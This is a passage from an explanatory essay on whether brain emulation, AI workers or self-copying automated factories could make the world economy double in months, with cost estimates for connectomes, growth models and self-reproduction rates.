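Both figures are probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled. A larval zebrafish fits its 100,000 neurons into 0.08 cubic millimetres, so $100 per neuron is $125 million per cubic millimetre. At that price, a mouse brain would cost about $60 billion and a human brain about $175 trillion, more than the world's annual output at market exchange rates. Storing the images would also take about an exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse and more than two thousand times as much for a person, though AI can compress them by a factor of up to 128.

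The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. If that continued, a mouse connectome would first cost less than $1 billion sometime between 2040 and the late 2050s, and a human one in the 2090s at the earliest. According to a more optimistic 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, a mouse connectome could take ten to fifteen years and several billion dollars.

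Costs could fall faster than they have on average. The latest AI tracing methods have cut the most important errors by at least 90%. Expansion microscopy makes brain tissue swell until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It has already imaged whole mouse brains much faster than electron microscopes can, although in less detail. Any predicted date for a human connectome depends mostly on a guess about how well such methods will work on a large brain.

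### Flies that play video games

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain in *Nature*. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses on the map by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also correctly predicted how some of the circuits for feeding and grooming work. The success of such a crude model suggests that wiring alone determines much of what these circuits do.

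In 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems claimed the first complete emulation of a fly brain in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on Shiu's paper, and that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years, but unless brain mapping speeds up enormously, the company would have to guess most of the mouse brain's wiring.

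After the male fly's connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The *Beat Saber* fly had learned one song and made little use of visual input. In other projects, programmers had attached a separate, trainable program to the connectome, and that program was responsible for most of the fly's behavior. Mineault considers getting from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

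Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues explain why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like her, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. They call such a model a simulation. An emulation has to produce the right behaviour through the same internal processes as the original brain. They scored existing models of animal brains on ten features, and none scored well on all ten.

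### What a wiring map leaves out

Scientists have had the worm's connectome for forty years, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated its 302 neurons. Current models reproduce particular behaviours, such as simple movements. This is probably the best evidence that a connectome is not enough to emulate a brain. Mineault lists some of what is missing: how much current each synapse passes, how long it takes, and how each neuron responds electrically. Neurons also affect one another through chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. Biologists have found more than a hundred such small signalling proteins in the zebrafish brain alone.

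One could measure these properties in a living brain, but so far only in small animals. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, roughly 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and 1 percent of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammal's brain, neuron by neuron, in the foreseeable future.

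Their solution is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then use that knowledge to predict how cells in larger brains behave. Expansion microscopy would help because it can label the proteins at each synapse. A zebrafish study by Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) suggests that this could work. They built a model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish and earlier findings about the cell types. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

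Predictions that hold for any fish are still far from capturing an individual fish. Flies' brains are much alike, and wiring explains much of what they do, whereas learning matters far more in a mammal's cortex. An employer who paid for a copy of a surgeon would want her skill, which presumably depends on small differences between her synapses and other people's. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a good test, which is to train an animal, scan its brain and see whether the emulation remembers the training. Shiu's simulated fly could not learn anything new, because its connections never change.

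### Desks before hands

Emulations could start with jobs that need only a screen and a keyboard. Hanson noted in 1994 that a janitor's job would be safe for longer than a programmer's. If desk work accounts for half of all wages, it makes up about a third of the economy's costs. Making it free would raise output by 50 percent if the economy needs desk work and everything else in fixed proportions, and by 125 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Either gain would be a one-time rise in output, after which the supply of drivers, builders and nurses would limit growth. Emulated researchers could keep growth higher for some time, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

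Hanson replies that emulations would also be good at physical work. Human brains control hands very well, and emulations running on computers in one building could operate robots in many places, as long as the distance caused no serious delay. The economy would then be short of robot bodies, which factories can make. Carmakers worldwide build about 90 million vehicles a year, so if they made one robot body in place of each vehicle, they would take about eleven years to make a billion. That would delay a new growth mode but not prevent it, because the first robots could help build more factories.

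### AI that borrows from the brain

The most serious objection is that brain research could produce a different kind of AI before it produced an emulation. To emulate a person, scientists need a complete scan, good models of every important type of cell and enough computing power. An AI developer may need only a useful idea from one part of the brain, and doesn't have to reproduce anyone's memories or personality. Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, raised this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

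Hanson's case for emulation rested on the opposite assumption, that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest problems people ever face. In that case, scientists could learn how small parts of the brain behave long before they understood how the whole brain thinks. The roadmap agrees that in principle they could know every part and still have no idea where intelligence comes from. But it says they would need some understanding of what the parts do, if only to check the results and decide which details to record.

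Some of that understanding has already proved useful in artificial intelligence. Convolutional networks, for years the standard method of recognising images, took their basic design from studies of the cat's visual system in the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone could map a cubic millimetre of brain. Mineault thinks the wiring of the fly's eye closely resembles one of these networks. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly's connectome, thinks the fly's nervous system could suggest how to design more efficient artificial systems, according to Live Science.

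Developers may not need such hints. Most of the recent progress in AI has come from training large networks on a lot of data, with little help from connectomes. A trained model with a trillion parameters fits into about one terabyte, less than a thousandth of the memory that even a simple human emulation would use. So an emulation that worked perfectly might still be too expensive to compete for many jobs.

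AI also makes emulation more feasible, since the software that traces neurons is a trained network. If progress in AI stalled before machines could do most human work, emulation could still provide the missing workers, and Hanson's argument would apply much as he wrote it. He accepted in the Extropy essay that the age of uploads would end once AI reached human level on hardware of similar cost. If AI reaches that point before anyone has emulated a mouse, emulation may still matter to people who want to be emulated, but it will come too late to start the next growth mode.

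## Could machine intelligence built from scratch do it?

AI systems could speed up growth in two ways. Companies could manufacture them to do the work of engineers, nurses and managers, without scanning a brain. AI could also do research, which would speed up improvements in technology, including AI itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, starts with AI that helps to produce goods and services and treats its effect on research separately. The distinction matters because most of the evidence so far concerns research at a few AI companies, while a new growth mode would have to change the whole economy.

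### Workers that companies can build

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, begins with a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is computers, and K is all other capital, including people's skills. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Hanson adds machine intelligence by letting L be the sum of human workers and machines that can do the same jobs.

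While computers are expensive, a machine worker would earn less than it cost, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until another one is worth no more than another ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall about as fast as computer prices. Growth in both periods follows the same formula:

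g = (a + αh + γp)/(1 − β − γ)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology, h is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. When machines take over, labour's exponent moves from α to γ, because the supply of labour now depends on the price of computers instead of the number of people. Hanson set a at 1 percent, h at 1.5 percent and β at 0.5. He let computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35.

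| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| α, the exponent on human labour | 0.25 | 0 |
| γ, the exponent on computers and machine workers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |

The result depends heavily on p. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the economy with machine workers would grow by 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 percent a year, no faster than before they arrived. If prices halved every four years instead of two, it would grow by 25 percent a year. So in this model, manufactured workers can start a growth mode only if computing keeps getting cheaper, because they let its falling price drive growth across the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, summarise Hanson's result as growth at roughly the rate at which computing improves, about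 40 percent a year, or a doubling every two years.

If doubling every input doubled output, the model would come close to an AK economy, where manufactured workers speed up growth even if prices stay the same. Raising the model's exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, machines that take over less than 4 percent of labour's weight in production cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. It is hard to trust a result much when it changes so greatly with the third decimal place of one exponent. Hanson chose the learning rates to reproduce today's growth, and he preferred his simpler model because it was more conservative.

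Machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three-quarters in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that output per person grows by 22 percent a year, and that people's advantage over machines is three times greater in a fairly hard job (at the 75th percentile) than in a fairly easy one (at the 25th).

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap a machine worker would have to be if technology stood still and computers never got cheaper. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the hardware for one worker costs less than

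$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. They assume that an AI worker needs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a common estimate for the brain, which would have cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. At that price, saving 20 percent of output is enough.

A monthly doubling needs growth about 28 times faster. By the same formula, a machine worker would have to cost about $130, or $1,300 if people reinvested everything they produced. Even these figures are optimistic, because the model lets huge numbers of cheap workers make up for missing buildings and tools. It also ignores wear, although companies often replace AI chips after about five years.

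### More ideas, more output, more workers

Tom Davidson's 2021 analysis for Coefficient Giving, which uses the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, gives a historical reason to take such figures seriously. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World economic growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

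The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown by a fairly steady 2 percent a year. If AI could do human work, including research, a richer economy could build more AI workers, which would restore the loop.

Erdil and Besiroglu put a number on this. If people can add to both capital and technology by investing, growth accelerates when

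β + r > 1

where β is the percentage by which output rises when there is 1 percent more of everything people can manufacture, and r is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when people put 1 percent more effort into research. They take r to be about 0.32, from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that new ideas get steadily harder to find.

As long as production needs people, β is capital's share of income, about one-third. That makes β + r about 0.65, so growth doesn't accelerate by itself. If machines can do all the work, β is 0.77 even on Hanson's cautious assumptions, and the sum is 1.09, enough for growth to accelerate. This is probably the best theoretical argument for explosive growth, since it holds even though ideas get harder to find. But the margin is thin. If r were 0.2, the sum would be 0.97 and growth would not accelerate.

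Davidson considered many objections, including that no large economy has ever grown by 30 percent a year and that some of the models predict infinite output. Another objection, that not even a part of the economy was growing explosively, is now much weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and the revenue of AI companies roughly threefold. AI computing and AI companies are still small parts of the economy, and they buy most of what they need from the rest of it.

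Economists were far more sceptical. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But nobody asked them about AI or about outcomes they considered unlikely, and on average they rated their expertise at six out of ten. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because the number of human researchers may stop growing.

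Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, provided that AI becomes advanced enough. They put the probability of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about 50 percent. Their estimate is higher even though it also accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and found none decisive. Governments could prevent such growth by restricting AI, but they would probably have to cooperate worldwide and for a long time, even as training AI kept getting cheaper. Shortages of land or energy could hold growth back, but critics rarely calculate how fast the economy could grow before that happened. Some customers will insist on human service, though Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who rely on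 this objection aren't really imagining machines that can do whatever a person can.

### When AI speeds up AI research

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. That depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. An AI that is better at research may make its successor only slightly better, in which case the process runs down.

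According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops in research and in the wider economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. To apply this general condition, one lists everything that accumulates, such as better software, chips and other capital. For each pair, one estimates how many percent faster the first would accumulate if there were 1 percent more of the second. These estimates form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

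If only software improves, the matrix has a single entry, E. This is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when software is 1 percent more efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months, and the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

- **With E = 0.6**, each doubling takes 32 percent longer than the last. The second takes almost eleven months and the fifth takes two years.
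- **With E = 1.2**, each doubling takes 13 percent less time. The second takes seven months and the third takes six, and after a little over five years the formula gives infinite efficiency.

An infinite result means that some limit outside the formula would stop the process first. The same is true of the "singularity" in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. It arrives within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The 5 percent figure suggests that AI would not have to transform other kinds of research before growth took off. But the simulation assumes that AI does all software research, and nobody has shown that it can.

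Cunningham and colleagues, who include one of the authors of that simulation, tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. Their condition is

r × e × k > 1

Here r is the return to research on AI software. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The term e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The term k measures how much the score rises as software becomes more efficient, and is estimated from past models at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

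Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point when spread over 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

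The true figure is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and faster staff don't speed up the computers that run their experiments. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would average 19 percent per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

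Better AI also strengthens the loop by earning more money to buy chips. At 9 percent per point, research alone gives a strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller formula adds two terms for the extra chips, one for training new models and one for research. If half of research spending goes on computing and each point on the index raises the chip budget by 1 percent, the total is about 0.7, still too low. If each point instead raises the budget by 5 percent, the total is almost 1.1.

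AI companies' revenue may well have grown by more than 5 percent per point, although much of the increase came from customers who were only starting to use AI. An AI company could therefore already be in an accelerating loop as long as it can buy chips and electricity from others, but the world economy as a whole has to produce its own.

Such a loop could also speed up progress only in the abilities that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow capabilities" and expect AI to acquire them mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI might then rapidly get better at improving AI software without getting much better at nursing or construction.

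Even AI research could stall after a spurt. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, the cost can fall by at most half. Some software improvements also help only when developers have more computing power for training, so progress would still depend on how fast factories make chips.

### Why 90 percent is so far from all

The main argument against explosive growth applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks limit how fast the economy grows. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further progress in producing them adds less and less to growth.

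Suppose machines do tasks that account for 90 percent of costs and get 30 percent better every year, while people do the rest and get 1 percent better. If the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output grows by about 26 percent a year at first. After ten years, the human tasks take up 58 percent of all spending and growth is down to 11 percent. After twenty years, growth is only a little over 2 percent, even though the machines are still improving by 30 percent a year.

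The next table shows the highest output the economy could reach if the machines cost nothing, their number was unlimited, and everyone moved to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output, in fixed proportions | Output, with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
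| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

A tenfold rise in output over twenty years would mean growth of 12 percent a year, with output doubling about every six years. But that is only just over three doublings, after which growth would depend on the last tenth of the work. The rise would also be smaller because real machines cost money. If they did 90 percent of the tasks at half the old cost, output would rise to only about 1.8 times its starting level.

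Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for this effect in American history. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation contributes to growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

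Computers have become far cheaper since the 1980s, yet growth has not accelerated, and the computer industry still accounts for only a few percent of American output. Growth is held back by "weak links", the tasks that resist automation. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

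The resulting forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation goes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti as expecting output to be 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario in their sceptical paper, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The post's author expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. Growth of 13 percent a year would double output in less than six years, which is well outside anything in the historical record and would be a new growth mode if it lasted.

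The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower. In 2024 he calculated that companies could profitably automate about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, saving about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains, he lowered this to less than 0.53 percent because tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success are harder for AI to learn.

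Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound for AI that does only a few percent of tasks a little more cheaply. But his figures for cost savings come from studies of early chatbots, and he assumed that AI would not learn to do most jobs within the decade. His estimate therefore can't show whether AI capable of most jobs could start a growth mode.

Davidson and colleagues have a better answer to the weak-link argument. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. As the table shows, when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the ceiling on output doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. If that share fell from 10 percent to 5 percent in one year and to 2.5 percent in the next, output could double each year. The share would have to keep halving for that growth to continue, though, and the last tasks are presumably the hardest to automate.

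The share could also rise again if people invent new kinds of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how people can keep a temporary advantage in new tasks because AI has no data yet to learn them from. If the new tasks closely resemble old ones, AI can take them over almost at once. How long people stay essential then depends on how fast new work appears compared with how fast AI learns to do it.

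### What AI companies have measured

AI systems already do a growing part of the research at the leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026). Cunningham and colleagues note that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months.

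The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Code can be needlessly long, someone has to check it, and a finished product also needs testing and customers. The eightfold rise in code is twice the gain that Anthropic's staff reported in their own productivity, which workers can misjudge. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. The AI in that trial is now well out of date, so the result is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than that current AI slows programmers down.

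Tests of research skill give mixed results. The best models beat people at making a piece of software run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail to find the cause of a complicated fault. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Many researchers had expected this kind of judgement to be the last thing AI would learn.

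AI researchers disagree about where this leads. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies, who may know more but also have more at stake. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. If so, AI research could speed up considerably before it had much effect on other industries.

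### What is missing in the wider economy

So far, AI has had little noticeable effect on other industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If AI added 0.8 percent to the output of the whole world economy every three years, a doubling time of 20 years would shorten to about eighteen and a half.

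Official figures leave out some of the benefit. People value free chatbots at considerably more than AI companies earn from them, according to another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Companies also tend to need years to reorganise around a new technology. These points weaken the survey as evidence against a later acceleration, but they are not evidence that one has begun.

Physical work is the largest gap. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a machine play chess than move around a room like a small child. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), named after this observation, shows that if even one essential physical task stayed impossible to automate, people would keep some jobs however much computing power there was. The paper assumes, but does not show, that such a task exists. A task that robots could do at great expense would only delay the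 change.

At the end of 2024 the world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement. If the number kept growing by 9 percent a year, it would take 62 years to reach a billion, which is fewer than one for every three workers today. Carmakers could increase the number much faster by switching to making robots, but only if someone designs a robot that can do the work of a plumber or a care assistant at a price employers would pay.

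Computing power depends on physical work too. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company may train a better AI in months, but it still has to wait for construction workers, electrical transformers and planning permission.

For the world economy to double in a few years, AI would have to do most of this physical work as well as most office work, and the set of tasks left to people would have to keep shrinking. An intelligence explosion could help by designing better robots and the software to control them. But the first billion robots would take time to build, because existing factories would have to make them, using metal from existing mines and electricity from existing power stations.

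## How fast could an automated economy copy its own factories?

If factories can make the workers, whether AI systems or emulations, the economy can grow only as fast as its factories, mines and power stations can make more of themselves. Their fastest possible rate is called the self-reproduction rate, or the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Because it covers the whole supply chain, it is a good check on Hanson's monthly doubling.

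### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, and its machines need no operators. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tons of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year and uses 10 tons of steel for each.

Suppose there are 100 machines, half in steelworks and half in machine shops. The machine shops can build 100 machines a year, which takes 1,000 tons of steel, exactly what the steelworks make. So 100 machines make another 100 in a year. If 10 percent wear out each year, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per year and doubles in just over nine months. With more than half the machines in the steelworks, steel would pile up unused, and with less than half, the machine shops would run short of it.

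The machine shops depend on the steelworks for steel, and the steelworks need new machines too, so the whole economy doubles much more slowly than the machine shops could alone. Each year the shops build twice as many machines as they have, which would let them double in about four months if they kept every new machine and had enough steel.

For a real economy, the calculation has to balance hundreds of industries at once. If x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year, the condition is

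x = Mx + Wx + gKx

M, W and K are tables with a row and a column for every industry. Per unit of yearly output, M gives the materials each industry uses up, W the replacements for its worn-out capital, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. The last term is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. In general, only one value of g balances the equation while every industry that growth depends on produces something. That value is the self-reproduction rate, and the corresponding x is the fastest-growing mix of industries.

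### From two industries to 398

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the American economy in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He combined the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with official data on each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out. He also added about $7 trillion of public roads, waterworks and power stations, so that the calculation would include the infrastructure that factories need.

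Binder assumed that machines do all the work and that every industry otherwise produces as it did in 2017. He then added costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

| Costs included | Usual hours | Round-the-clock staffing | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
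| Costlier mining and fuel as well | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays as well | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary saving instead of reinvesting everything | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

For manufacturing, the middle column uses a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency while still stopping for normal maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two right-hand columns.

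Replacing the workers costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot that works almost all the time, doing work worth $30 an hour, produces about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing speed as Erdil and Besiroglu, which implies that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers.

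But the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at usual hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 40 percent in his own estimate of the growth rate.

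Construction delays matter because materials produce nothing while they sit in an unfinished factory. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average material waits about half the construction time. Binder assumed six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

The energy assumption is the weakest part of the one-year result. To allow for poorer ores and more expensive energy, Binder doubled the capital that mines and oil wells need. However, he calculates that building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. When he replaced fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing rose from 0.9 to 1.5 years,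 not counting construction delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed. In his August article, he accepts that an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

The result isn't peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their figures, and the rest had an average doubling time of 1.3 years. France could double in about a year and Germany in 1.8.

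In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5 percent of output today to 20 percent and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while most consumer goods and services would disappear. Binder therefore measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. This partly answers the weak-link argument, because machines that make machines don't need lawyers or babysitters. Output of steel, energy and robots could double every year while human services stayed scarce. But gross world product includes services, so it might grow more slowly than Binder's figures suggest.

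### Starting from today's economy

An economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries needs time to change it. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 80 machines in steelworks and only 20 in machine shops. Even if every new machine goes to the machine shops, the economy takes about eight months to reach the right mix. By then it has 149 machines, compared with 187 if it had been balanced from the start. After that it grows at the full rate.

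Binder modelled the same shift for the United States with 71 industries, holding consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals doubled within months because they start out small. Energy was slowest because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. With round-the-clock staffing, an average construction delay of half a year and half of output saved, energy production took 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Converting existing buildings saved a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory use.

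The delay depends little on how much investors spend at first. In a simpler version of the model, if they put 13 percent of GDP (roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital) into an industry that copies itself, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve.

### Cheaper factories and older methods

Companies chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes they can choose again but have no new technology.

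He begins with the change he is most confident about, removing what only people need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. With construction delays included, this gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. He then brings ordinary factories closer to the standard of the best, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and uses more labour in place of equipment. Together these changes cut the doubling time to about six months. His upper estimates of how much cheaper each kind of machine could be came from the AI model Claude, and he says no measurements support them.

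Binder also looked at older American production methods. In 1947, factories used more workers and less equipment for the same output, and the economy's self-reproduction rate was more than twice as high as in 2017. If robots make labour cheap, an old steel mill with fifty workers can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. For 97 products he could compare over time, Binder picked the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gave a doubling time of just under five months, within his overall range of four to eight months.

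Going much further is difficult because delays cost more as growth speeds up. Suppose capital produces A times its own value each year, people reinvest everything, nothing wears out, and new capital takes τ years to start working. Then growth satisfies

g = A × e^(−gτ)

With A = 2 and a delay of half a year, the economy doubles in about seven months. Making capital ten times more productive only triples the growth rate, which cuts the doubling time to about two and a half months. Doubling every month with the same delay would require an A of about 530, which means capital would produce its own value in less than 17 hours. With a two-week delay, A would need to be only about 11. Monthly doublings therefore require people or robots to finish new factories within weeks.

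### How fast an energy supply can copy itself

Every factory needs energy, and so does building the power stations that supply it. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to yield the energy that was needed to build it. If that time is T, energy production can't grow faster than

g = 1/T

even if all the energy goes into building more power sources. With a payback time of ten days, g is at most 0.1 per day, so energy production can double in a week at best. Today's energy sources take roughly a year to pay back, which limits them to doubling about every eight months.

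Binder designed a solar power system with a much shorter payback time. Its panels are a plastic film about as light as ordinary paper, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Each of the film's two light-absorbing layers is half a micrometre thick. The system also includes iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. He designed all of it to last only one year, because in an economy that doubles every few months, equipment that lasts 25 years would be a negligible part of the total for nearly all its life.

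If its materials take as much energy to make as they do today, the system would generate that much energy in 10.4 days, so it could double in about seven. Including the energy to build the factories that make it raises that to 13 days, and production delays raise it to 16. The time ranges from 9 to 23 days across designs with and without batteries and long power lines. Allowing up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each step of the supply chain would raise that range to about ten days to a month.

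Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls this the only public example its authors can think of. Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers don't yet make the solar cells at large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the power people use now, unless engineers found other sources or changed the design.

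The result is also a limit only on energy production. In the present economy, even if energy were free, Binder's fastest doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks production of chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up than energy production, and he hasn't calculated how fast it could get.

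### Robot factories, then smaller machines

Davidson and Hadshar described a similar expansion a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect three stages.

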